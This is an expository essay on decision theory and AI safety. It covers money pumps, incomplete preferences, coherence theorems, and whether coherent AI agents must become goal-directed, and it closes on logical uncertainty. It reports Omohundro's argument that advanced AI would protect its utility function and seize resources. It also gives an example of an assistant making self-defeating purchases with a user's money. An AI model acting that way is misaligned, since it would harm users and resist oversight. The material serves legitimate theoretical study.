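People often defend the Allais choices by saying that winning nothing is worse after giving up a certain million, because of the regret. If so, "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", and the choices do not violate independence. To test the axiom without this complication, one can suppose that the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. Anyone who still makes both choices needs a defence other than regret.

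### Sticking to a plan

One such defence is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book. A resolute agent evaluates whole plans at the start, picks the best, and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else. The person with the A-or-C ticket plans to refuse every offer. When the coin gives them A and the trader offers B, they refuse and keep their penny.

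Hammond proved in 1988 that two conditions on choices over time imply independence. The first is that the agent carries out its plans, and the second is that its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. Resolute agents satisfy the first condition and reject the second. Gustafsson calls the second condition decision-tree separability, and he assumes it in all his money pumps for transitivity, independence and completeness.

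In an online debate in 2026, critics of independence argued on these grounds that the axiom is stronger than rational choice requires. They compared it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from his other postulates before finding that geometry can be consistent without it. They were right that an agent can violate independence and lose nothing, since sticking to a plan is enough to prevent exploitation. They also claimed that foresight alone gives the same protection, but the trader who charges a penny to go away exploits agents who use foresight and lack resolve.

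Their main example was an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, and so bets differently when gains compound than when they add up. This example is weaker, because an investor who always ranks gambles by the expected logarithm of final wealth satisfies independence. Changes in the market alter which bet is best without altering how the investor ranks final results.

Gustafsson objects that resolute choice becomes implausible once one explains how it works. If the agent acts against its preference at the moment of choice, it is irrational, because its preferences already include everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, it avoids the money pump only by abandoning the preferences under criticism. If adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate, it has used an option that was not part of the original problem and that might have prohibitive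 drawbacks. If it values keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is honouring a sunk cost, since whatever it could have had earlier is now out of reach.

A defender can answer that the plan was a response to the whole gamble, including the possibilities that did not occur, and that it is a mistake to evaluate only the part that remains. Sticking to a plan does help in some situations. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver can tell that the traveller will pay on reaching town. A traveller who considers only what is still possible will have no reason to pay once in town, and so will be left in the desert. But the driver responds to the traveller's disposition, and nothing in Allais's lotteries responds to the chooser's. The money pump for independence therefore persuades only those who already agree that lost possibilities should not affect a present choice.

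### Continuity

Someone who would refuse even the smallest risk of death for a second candy bar violates continuity, like the people in Levin's example who refuse to risk their lives for $10. Suppose this person is about to receive two candy bars along with a tiny risk of death, and a trader offers to remove the risk for ten cents. If they prefer two bars minus ten cents to one bar, they will pay the trader the full ten cents however small the risk is.

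The change in probability is never exactly zero, so the agent always gets something it values in return. Gustafsson therefore calls this only "almost" a money-pump argument. It needs an extra principle against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, and he concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could keep for free. He adds that someone who considers death infinitely bad should be willing to pay *any* finite sum to remove the risk, which seems fanatical. That willingness may be fanatical without being inconsistent. Agents with lexicographic or infinitesimal utilities have exactly these preferences, and Pedersen and Alexander's theorem shows that a ban on sure losses permits them.

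### Completeness

The raffle entrant could not compare two tickets, and adding a penny to either ticket would not have helped them decide. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none if the egg comes with a dollar.

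Gaps can show up even if a preference is only a disposition to choose. Someone with a gap between the egg and the album may sometimes pick the album over the egg with the dollar, and sometimes pick the plain egg over the album, but will never pick the plain egg over the egg with the dollar. They are not indifferent between the egg and the album, even though they always choose one.

A person with a gap between two options has compared them and still does not rank either at least as high as the other. Not having compared them yet is not enough for a gap, because Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way on comparing them. He thinks completeness requires only that an agent have such dispositions, much as a calculator has a method for working out sums without storing every answer.

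Thornley disputes the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that certain "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. He examined the theorems people cite and found that none of them proves this. The representation theorems are not about losses, and the Dutch book theorems and Cox's theorem constrain only beliefs.

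The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy that specifies what to do after each possible observation is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley finds the same gap in a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities and is apparently the original source of the claim.

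A simple money pump exists for incomplete preferences, but it does not force anyone to lose. Call the egg with the dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. The owner of A+ has no preference between A+ and B, so they may swap. They also have no preference between B and A, so they may swap again and end up a dollar poorer. However, their preferences don't require them to make either swap. Thornley points out that they can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. If they follow this policy after swapping A+ for B, they will refuse to swap B for A, because A is worse than A+.

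The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose an agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. Since it looked ahead, at least one of these is not worse than X. Now suppose the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, which leaves Z. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity X would be better than both, which contradicts the claim that at least one of them is not worse than X.

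Gustafsson has a pump that is meant to force a loss. The agent starts with the egg, and the series ends as soon as it accepts an offer:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. Suppose its gap between the egg and the album is wide enough that a dollar or two either way doesn't create a preference. The argument relies on a rule of precaution, under which the agent doesn't turn down an option if doing so might leave it with a worse version of that option and cannot lead to anything it prefers. At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either the egg or the album minus $1. Refusing the third offer might therefore lead to the album minus $1, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so it accepts the album. At the second offer,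 the agent is then choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might take either. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to the egg minus $2, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus $1, so it accepts and pays $1 for an egg it already had.

The argument depends on the rule of precaution, which Gustafsson derives from several other principles. Someone who turns down the album and then takes the album minus $1 has made an irrational sequence of choices. If their beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of those choices must be irrational. The last choice cannot be, because by then the free album is gone and they do not prefer the egg to the album minus $1, so turning down the album must be. Since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the person will do later, turning down the album was irrational even if they go on to keep the egg.

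An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids the money pump. Having refused to pay $1, it will not pay $2, and having refused the album, it will not take the album minus $1. It therefore ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing. Gustafsson replies that nothing would be wrong with taking the album minus $1 at the last step, since the free album, which was the reason to avoid it, is no longer available. This reply again relies on decision-tree separability. But he acknowledges that the main objection to resolute choice does not apply here, because the policy never requires the agent to choose something it likes less. His rule also condemns an agent that is *certain* it will keep the egg and is right about that, though it is hard to see what such an agent has done wrong.

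Incomplete preferences need not lead to a loss, since an agent who has them can avoid it by following Thornley's policy. This matters beyond completeness because Gustafsson uses that axiom as a premise in his arguments for full transitivity, the usual form of independence, and continuity. Without completeness, his pumps still count against cycles of strict preference. They also support a weaker form of independence, under which someone who prefers A to B must not prefer a mixture containing B to the same mixture with A in place of B. An agent can obey both restrictions and still have many gaps in its preferences.

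### Agents that keep their gaps

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only when it strictly prefers what it would get. This policy protects an agent that starts with A+, since it never trades A+ away. But an agent that starts with A, and could swap it for B and then swap B for A+, will refuse the first trade and miss out on the extra dollar. Thornley notes that this is also a dominated strategy, even though no trader profits from it.

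Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that a refined rule avoids both problems. The agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another currently acceptable plan. It then never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would have permitted it to. The proofs cover decisions under uncertainty, including cases where an event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, as long as the agent reasons backwards from its later choices.

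Petersen assumes something weaker than transitivity: that no cycle of "at least as good" comparisons contains a strict preference. This amounts to Jeffrey's requirement that preferences be coherently extendible, so that requirement is enough to avoid money pumps if the agent also follows the right rule for choosing.

Petersen argues that such an agent can keep its gaps even when it acts as if it had a preference. Once it has turned down A+ for B, for example, it will always keep B when someone offers A, just as if it preferred B. He gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. If the agent knows what decisions lie ahead, it chooses among complete plans at the start, and nothing that happens later narrows its preferences. If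 it meets options it had never thought of, its behaviour may come to resemble that of an agent with fewer gaps, but he proves limits on how far this can go.

One objection, raised in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that this merely moves all the narrowing to the first moment. The objection has some force if we want the agent's later behaviour to remain open, but it does not show that the agent loses anything, or that it had complete preferences when it chose its plan.

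### What counts as a coherence theorem

Several readers rejected Thornley's title. One commenter said that the cited theorems are obviously relevant to coherence, and that one could equally say there are no voting impossibility theorems because people dispute their assumptions. The commenter also asked for a realistic example of a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences. Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* uses the term more loosely. It says that, "broadly speaking", such theorems connect the lack of a consistent preference ordering with dominated strategies, but warns that the details are more complicated.

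There are plenty of coherence theorems in that sense. Thornley accepts this but points out that they are not enough for the argument, which needs a theorem about *every* agent that fails to maximise expected utility. He also denies attacking a straw man, since he disputes only the claim that each such agent would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation, however unlikely.

Wentworth objected that critics concentrate on the wrong theorem. In his view, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not the main coherence theorem, and may not be one at all, because it takes probabilities as given. He thinks the important ones, such as the complete class theorem, derive an agent's probabilities from the fact that it does not waste resources. This is a fair account of why those theorems are interesting, but it does not remove the assumption of completeness. Wentworth himself sees a problem,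 because an idealised financial market wastes nothing yet does not in general behave like a single expected-utility maximiser. He suspects that nobody has yet found the real coherence theorem.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) proves a result without trades or money. An agent moves from state to state, and its current state and action fully determine the next state. Only the final state has value. The theorem is that some policies cannot be optimal unless all final states are equally valuable.

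For example, suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, whichever room the robot starts in must be at least as valuable as the other two, so all three must have the same value.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at time *t* is the highest value the agent can reach from it:

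*V*(*S*, *t*) = max *V*(*S*′, *t* + 1),

where *S*′ ranges over the states it can reach in one step. Suppose an agent sometimes moves to X when it could have moved to Y, and sometimes does the reverse at the same time step. If its policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal value at that point, and so must the final states that the agent reaches from them. These equalities can form chains. If the chains connect all the final states, every final state has the same value. If they do not, one can sort the final states into groups and number the groups so that the policy is optimal for those unequal values.

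The theorem assumes that utility depends only on the final state. If each step could carry its own reward, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does. Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer the complaint that anything can be described as maximising some utility function. The description has content once we fix what the utility is about. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asks why we should expect an advanced agent to care only about the final state. The result also involves no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent does not know which state it is in.

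It does not settle the dispute over completeness either, because it gives every final state a single number, which makes any two states comparable. Suppose the robot has a preferential gap between each pair of rooms. It can then stay put without ever ending in a room it likes less than one it could have reached. No utility function that gives the rooms unequal values makes this policy optimal. Calling the robot indifferent would also be wrong, because a dollar left in another room might not get it to move.

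## What coherence implies about an agent's behaviour

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem lets us draw conclusions from a robot's movements because it assumes that the robot can value only the room it ends up in. The best-known argument about how coherent agents behave, from Yudkowsky, leaves open what they value. He argues that an agent that does not waste the things it values will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser.

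### From avoiding waste to a consistent price

In one example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator called Robert has a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. A liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny costs $1 million and saves one. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves about 100.

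Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines. The same million dollars would have saved 30 people instead of one, so his spending is dominated. If he cannot save more lives by moving money around, then some price per life fits all his choices: he has bought everything cheaper and refused everything dearer. Robert may dislike putting a price on a life and never think of a number. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well. (Large options make the result approximate. With $4 million left, he cannot afford a $5 million programme that saves 15 people, and may have to settle for a $4 million one that saves 8.)

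Robert may also value a child's life more than an old person's, but he still needs a consistent rate of exchange. If he gives up 8 old people to save 2 children in one decision, and gives up 2 children to save 4 old people in another, he has lost 4 old people and saved no extra children.

Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to uncertain outcomes with bets, and considers the complete class theorem the real proof. Since perfect coherence is often too expensive to compute, his prediction about advanced AI concerns only what people could notice. It has roughly these steps:

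1. Violations of the axioms correspond to dominated behaviour.
2. Strong and general enough optimisation removes dominated behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. If people can predict a violation, it must be cheap to compute.
4. People will therefore be unable to predict any violations in the behaviour of a sufficiently optimised agent.

An agent could fit this description and still waste a lot in ways too complicated for people to detect. The first step is also too strong, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated choices.

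### A premise about advanced AI

Nobody can examine an AI system that does not exist yet, so an argument that applies to any design is attractive. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with goals would turn those goals into utility functions, maximise the functions, and protect them from modification. Protecting one's utility function and acquiring resources are both convergent instrumental subgoals, meaning that they are useful for achieving almost any final goal. If coherence alone showed that every very intelligent system maximises expected utility, one could apparently expect all such systems to compete with people for resources.

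In a comment on *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah recalls often hearing arguments that amounted to this: superintelligent agents will exist; they will be rational and so satisfy the VNM axioms; we can therefore model them as expected-utility maximisers; so they will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals and kill everyone. Shah rejects the last step. Omohundro's paper started by assuming that AI systems have goals, which the shortened argument leaves out.

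Yudkowsky's essay does not clearly make that mistake. It concludes that an agent doing as well as possible at something has consistent values "for all the thingies it's trying to optimize". On that reading, coherence describes how an agent with goals should pursue them, and we need a separate reason to think that a given system has goals.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's argument, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, uses a simple construction. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history, meaning everything that has happened so far. For any policy, define

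*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

If *U* is added up over 100 steps, a robot that does nothing but twitch scores 100. This is the highest possible total, and any policy that ever deviates from twitching scores less, so the robot maximises this utility function. It would do so even if the world were full of chance events, because it scores 1 at every step whatever happens. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and for one that follows a randomly generated list of instructions.

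Coherence alone rules out no behaviour unless something restricts what the outcomes can be. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, an observer sees only one, and can always suppose that the agent ranks it above the rest. This does not contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, and if the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, they require only a transitive ranking of outcomes.

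The twitching robot has no goals in the ordinary sense. Shah calls behaviour goal-directed if it seems intuitively to aim at something, and does not define the term formally. Such a robot could still be intelligent, in that it could have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many results, without any of this affecting what it does. Shah agrees that nobody is likely to build such a system, but this is because of what builders want, and cannot be deduced from the axioms.

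The construction also weakens the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to disaster. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and someone mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which a person needlessly stubs a toe. That mistake is harmless. The worry makes more sense for an agent that pursues a slightly mistaken version of some broad goal. Shah does expect a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, since the function would have to be fairly simple.

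### Preferences at a moment and behaviour over time

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees with Shah but thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he explains that the VNM axioms apply to an agent's hypothetical preferences at a single moment. The outcomes exclude one another, so nobody can watch the agent receive one and then start again with the others. After the agent receives one, its preferences can change without violating any axiom, as when someone who has won a million dollars cares less about smaller prizes. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about what people will observe over time, so it needs a different definition of coherence.

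Ngo tests two readings of "outcome" on a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may like round trips, and Shah's construction applies. Yudkowsky's essay treats a similar circle of taxi rides as waste, so he must have a narrower kind of outcome in mind.

The natural alternative is to treat outcomes as states, meaning snapshots of the world at an instant. The value of a state is then a fixed amount for the state itself plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. If the traveller could have stayed in San Francisco, no such values explain the trip. But no coherence theorem requires an agent to value states rather than histories, and many reasonable people do not. An author may want at least one person to read their book in every year of the next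 thousand. No snapshot shows whether this has happened, because the records might be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

Even if we treat states as outcomes, the traveller does not return to exactly the same state, because they are older and have new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later has also, strictly speaking, faced two different choices. We ignore such details because people seldom care about them, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them a great deal. An observer therefore cannot use the theorems to settle how finely to divide outcomes, the same problem that threatened to make the transitivity axiom empty.

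Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. In a later note he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument. His examples show that neither definition supports Yudkowsky's prediction as it stands. They do not rule out a more modest approach that starts by finding out which differences matter to a particular agent.

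### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can change how likely different behaviours are, even if it makes none of them impossible. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. An observer can always invent preferences that fit what an agent does, but the agent's actual preferences may conflict.

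Her example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs these goals differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. It may instead have wanted this sequence of purchases.

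Grace defends the idea of preferences separate from behaviour by comparing two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off.

Agents could become more coherent by revising their own preferences or having their makers revise them. A selection process could also favour less wasteful agents, or wasteful agents could lose out in competition. Grace expects the result to resemble the original agent with fewer conflicts. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a preference for some elaborate sequence of trades. The more coherent agent also pursues its aims more effectively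 because it stops working against itself. If that is typical, pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and twitching robots will be rare.

It is unclear how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to become coherent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the conflict in its preferences, the realistic risk of loss must be large enough to be worth its attention, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its preferences.

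In later discussion, Shah and Grace largely agreed. Grace distinguished agents that weakly have goals, meaning they are sometimes drawn towards certain outcomes, from agents that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. The pressure can turn the first kind of agent into the second, but it probably does not affect a system with no goals. Shah therefore considered the step from being intelligent to having any goals the weakest part of the argument. He thought this step was likely but not obvious, and in 2021 he doubted that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

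Ngo was less satisfied, because Grace's account of an internal preference still relied on what the agent tends to do. He compared expected utility to health points, which determine when a game character dies. One can prove theorems about health points, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with as many of them as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a points system that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo accepted this use of points but not their use in design. His analogy is a good reason not to treat a utility function as a description of how an AI system works inside. It is a weaker objection to Grace's claim, which requires only that some agents have conflicting motives and tend to resolve them.

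### Whose loss it is

A more basic objection is that an incoherent agent may have no motive to become coherent. Something counts as a loss only according to the agent's existing preferences, which conflict with one another. Grace herself is unsure whether such an agent should want to change by its own standards.

The pizza-lover who paid a penny to swap their way back to mushroom prefers mushroom with the penny to mushroom without it. They regret the swaps because of this preference, but they also hold the three preferences behind the swaps, which together give them reason to pay. AI Impacts suggests that an agent might infer that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of good exchanges. The theorem shows that the preferences conflict, but not which to give up.

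Incoherence in one preference can spread to others. Suppose someone considers a loaf of bread exactly as good as $1 and also as $2. They are willing to buy it for $2 and sell it for $1. If they do this often enough, they lose all their money, even though they are indifferent to each trade. Judged by those trades, being rich is no better for them than being poor, and becoming coherent is no better than staying as they are.

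In practice people do not reason this way. They are usually more sure that they want to keep their money than that they want any particular swap, so they revise the preference they are less sure of. An AI system might do the same, depending on how it handles conflicts, which the theorem does not cover. An outside party with consistent preferences can also easily see the loss. The gym member knows that $6 for a worse membership is a bad deal, and the assistant's developer has reason to fix it. However, AI Impacts points out that it is then less clear whether coherence adds anything to the developer's wish for the assistant to share their preferences.

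### When coherence has observable content

Robert's purchase of the transplant was evidence of waste because the example specified what he cared about. To infer waste from a real agent's behaviour, an observer needs a fixed set of outcomes, independent knowledge of the agent's preferences over them, and reason to think the agent can notice a dominated choice.

We have to fix what counts as an outcome before interpreting an agent's behaviour. If outcomes are numbers of lives saved, saving one person with money that could have saved 30 is a failure. If they may also include "Robert kept a promise to Johnny's parents", the same purchase could be the best one available. We can restrict outcomes without reducing them to snapshots of a single moment. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a study of how to express goals as rewards, starts with preferences over histories and adds an axiom that accommodates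 several standard ways of combining rewards over time. But we could still choose rewards at each step that favour whatever the agent does, so we must also limit what the rewards depend on.

To test whether an agent's choices are coherent, we have to learn its preferences from something other than those choices, or Shah's construction will fit the choices. We could infer the preferences from what the agent does in simpler situations, or from what its developers trained it to do, although it may not have acquired the preferences they intended. Researchers who test language models for coherence face the same difficulty.

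Whether an agent can notice that a choice is dominated depends on how much calculation that takes. It is easy to see that ten dialysis machines save more people than one transplant. But suppose Robert has thousands of programmes to choose from and must fund each one in full or not at all. Finding the set that saves the most lives within his budget is then a knapsack problem. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time, and finding one would prove that P equals NP. Robert may therefore spend his budget on a dominated set of programmes even though he always prefers saving more lives to saving fewer. His mistake would be one of arithmetic, because the price list in front of him already determines the right answer.

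## How uncertainty about logic conflicts with the probability axioms

Robert did not know which set of programmes would save the most lives, although his price list determined the answer. The probability axioms rule out this kind of ignorance. Normalization requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, and the other axioms extend this requirement to everything that follows from what an agent believes.

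Suppose A logically implies B.

1. "B or not B" is a logical truth, so its credence is 1. B and "not B" cannot both be true, so by additivity *c*(B) + *c*(not B) = 1.
2. A and "not B" cannot both be true either, because A implies B. So *c*(A or not B) = *c*(A) + *c*(not B).
3. No credence is above 1, since the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1 and neither is negative. So *c*(A) + *c*(not B) ≤ 1.
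4. Replacing *c*(not B) with 1 − *c*(B) gives *c*(A) ≤ *c*(B).

The agent must therefore be at least as confident in every consequence of A as it is in A, however long the proof that connects them. It must also have the same credence in any two statements that imply each other.

A short list of basic facts about addition and multiplication implies the correct value of every digit of π, so an agent with a credence of 0.99 in that list must have a credence of at least 0.99 in each correct digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that if the 87,653rd digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper traces awareness of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

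The axioms' demand for certainty about logical truths is easy to miss because it causes no trouble in textbook examples. Pettigrew describes someone who tosses a coin twenty times to decide between two hypotheses about its bias. They need only trivial logic, such as the fact that a coin that did not land heads landed tails. The demand looks less reasonable for a first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to assess Peirce's law, "if (if (if *p* then *q*) then *p*) then *p*". The formula is true in all four rows of its table, so the axioms require the student to be certain of it before drawing the table. Pettigrew thinks the student is surely not irrational to begin with some doubt and become more confident with each row.

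Conditionalization cannot describe the student's progress either. Learning E changes the credence in H to *c*(H and E)/*c*(E). If E is a logical truth, *c*(E) is 1 and *c*(H and E) equals *c*(H), so the credence in H stays the same. An agent that obeys the axioms and updates in this way never learns anything by thinking, but scientists do. In 1915 Einstein showed that the general theory of relativity accounts for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The derivation was new, and it was a good reason to be more confident in the theory.

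### Betting on a digit of π

Savage raised the problem himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with his theory only by computing the digit, which Savage thought wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

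Suppose the prize for naming the quadrillionth decimal digit is $1. A guess has one chance in ten of winning, so it is worth 10 cents, and knowing the digit is worth $1. Computing the digit is worthwhile only if it costs less than 90 cents, and it would cost vastly more. This is a sensible way to decide, but it uses a credence of 0.1, which the axioms forbid. An agent that obeyed them would already give the correct digit a credence of 1, so it would pay nothing for any calculation. The theory therefore can't be used to decide when a calculation is worth its cost.

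Ian Hacking, in a paper published alongside Savage's, distinguished three situations:

- *A costly algorithm.* The person knows a method, but using it costs more than the answer is worth. The quadrillionth digit is an example.
- *An unknown algorithm.* A method exists, but the person does not know it. A student who has never heard of truth tables is in this position with Peirce's law.
- *No algorithm.* No method answers every question of the relevant kind. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth.

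Someone who has an algorithm that is expensive to run could satisfy the probability axioms but chooses not to. If an algorithm exists but is unknown, someone would have to discover it first. When no algorithm exists, no amount of money or ingenuity will produce a general method.

The Dutch book theorem applies regardless of these differences, and it also applies to much easier questions. Since π is 3.141592…, its sixth decimal is 2. Suppose an agent has not worked this out and gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. If it sells a bookmaker a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 2, it loses 90 cents in every logically possible world. The ten credences add up to 1, as additivity requires, and the agent loses only because it is unsure of a mathematical truth.

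The accuracy argument leads to the same conclusion. The squared errors of the ten credences add up to 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. For an agent with a credence of 1 in the digit 2 and 0 in the rest, the total is zero in every logically possible world.

Two agents are considering the quadrillionth decimal. The cautious one gives each digit a credence of 0.1, and the dogmatic one is certain, for no reason, that it is a 7. The cautious agent violates the axioms whatever the digit is, while the dogmatic agent satisfies them if it is a 7. Yet by any ordinary standard the cautious agent is more reasonable. If the chance of a 7 is one in ten, the dogmatic agent's expected penalty is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, twice the cautious agent's 0.90.

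Both arguments depend on the list of worlds used to decide whether a loss is sure. Pettigrew, following Hacking, points out that they establish the probability axioms only if every world on the list is logically possible. The mathematics does not require that choice. A list containing only the actual world would be too strict, because it would make every losing bet a sure loss. Anyone who bet on heads and saw tails would have been irrational, even with no way of knowing how the coin would land. But the agent that sold the ticket on a remote digit of π may have had no feasible way of knowing the digit either, so a defender of the axioms has to explain why its ignorance is different.

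### No program can comply

In arithmetic, the problem is more than the amount of computation required. A sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, if the axioms prove it, and refutable if they prove its negation. An agent that is certain of the axioms must give every theorem a credence of 1 and every refutable sentence a credence of 0. If the axioms are consistent, no program can compute such credences.

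The proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*, calls the consistent guessing problem. The task is to predict whether a program will answer yes or no. If the program runs forever without answering, either prediction is acceptable, but the predictor must always make one.

1. Suppose some program C computes the credences. For any program M and input *x*, there is a sentence of arithmetic which states that M answers yes on *x*. If M does answer yes, the sentence is a theorem, because one can write out M's computation as a proof. If M answers no, the sentence is refutable for the same reason.
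2. Turn C into a predictor. Predict yes if the credence in the sentence is above 1/2, and no otherwise. (If C gives only approximate values, an error of less than 1/4 does not matter.) This predictor always makes a prediction, and it is right whenever M answers.
3. Write a program Q that takes the text of any program M, looks up the prediction for M running on its own text, and gives the opposite answer.
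4. Run Q on its own text. Q always answers, so the prediction about Q must be right. But Q has just given the opposite of that prediction, which is a contradiction. So C cannot exist.

Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences *recursively inseparable* because no program that always finishes can sort sentences into two groups, with all the theorems in one and all the refutable sentences in the other. In his post, Aaronson credits Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook with essentially the same argument.

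The proof uses only the cut at 1/2, so it also shows that no program can guarantee a credence above 0.51 in every theorem and below 0.49 in every refutable sentence. According to *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, this task is still strictly easier than Turing's halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. A device that could do the task would not necessarily let anyone solve the halting problem.

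One might hope to escape by being less than certain of arithmetic. The same inseparability holds for Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory with so few axioms that one can join them into a single sentence R. Suppose a program's credences obey the probability axioms for first-order logic, and it gives R some credence above 0, however small. Then another program can compute

*c*(S and R)/*c*(R)

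for any sentence S. This ratio is 1 if R implies S and 0 if R refutes S, so it would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. A program that obeys the axioms must therefore give R a credence of exactly 0.

Programs like this exist. One assigns probability 1 to the claim that the universe contains a single object, and evaluates every sentence by checking whether it is true in that universe. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against this program, but it also assigns probability 1 to the sentence "0 = 1", because both numerals must name the same object.

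*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) discusses a condition that excludes such agents. Every satisfiable sentence, meaning every sentence true in at least one logically possible world, should have a credence above 0. Otherwise an agent that wrongly gives a satisfiable sentence a credence of 0 can never correct the mistake by conditionalization, because no evidence raises a credence of 0. Credences that meet this condition exist mathematically. Given a list of all the satisfiable sentences, one can give a weight of 1/2 to a world where the first is true, 1/4 to a world where the second is true, and so on. But no program can produce that list. R is satisfiable, so an agent that meets the condition gives R a positive credence, which makes the agent's credences uncomputable.

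The theorem rules out a general method, but not success on a particular finite list of statements, since for any such list there is a program that prints the right credences from a table. A critic may object that real agents consider only finitely many statements. However, somebody has to fill in the table, and anyone who doesn't already know the answers would need to calculate them or guess. Limiting the agent to a finite list therefore replaces a task that no program can do with one that may just take a great deal of computation.

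### Possible but expensive

The same contrast between dogmatic and open-minded agents appears in propositional logic, which deals only with statements built from simpler ones using "and", "or" and "not". One can always check whether such a statement is a logical truth by drawing up its truth table, but the number of rows doubles with each additional basic statement. A table for 300 basic statements has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

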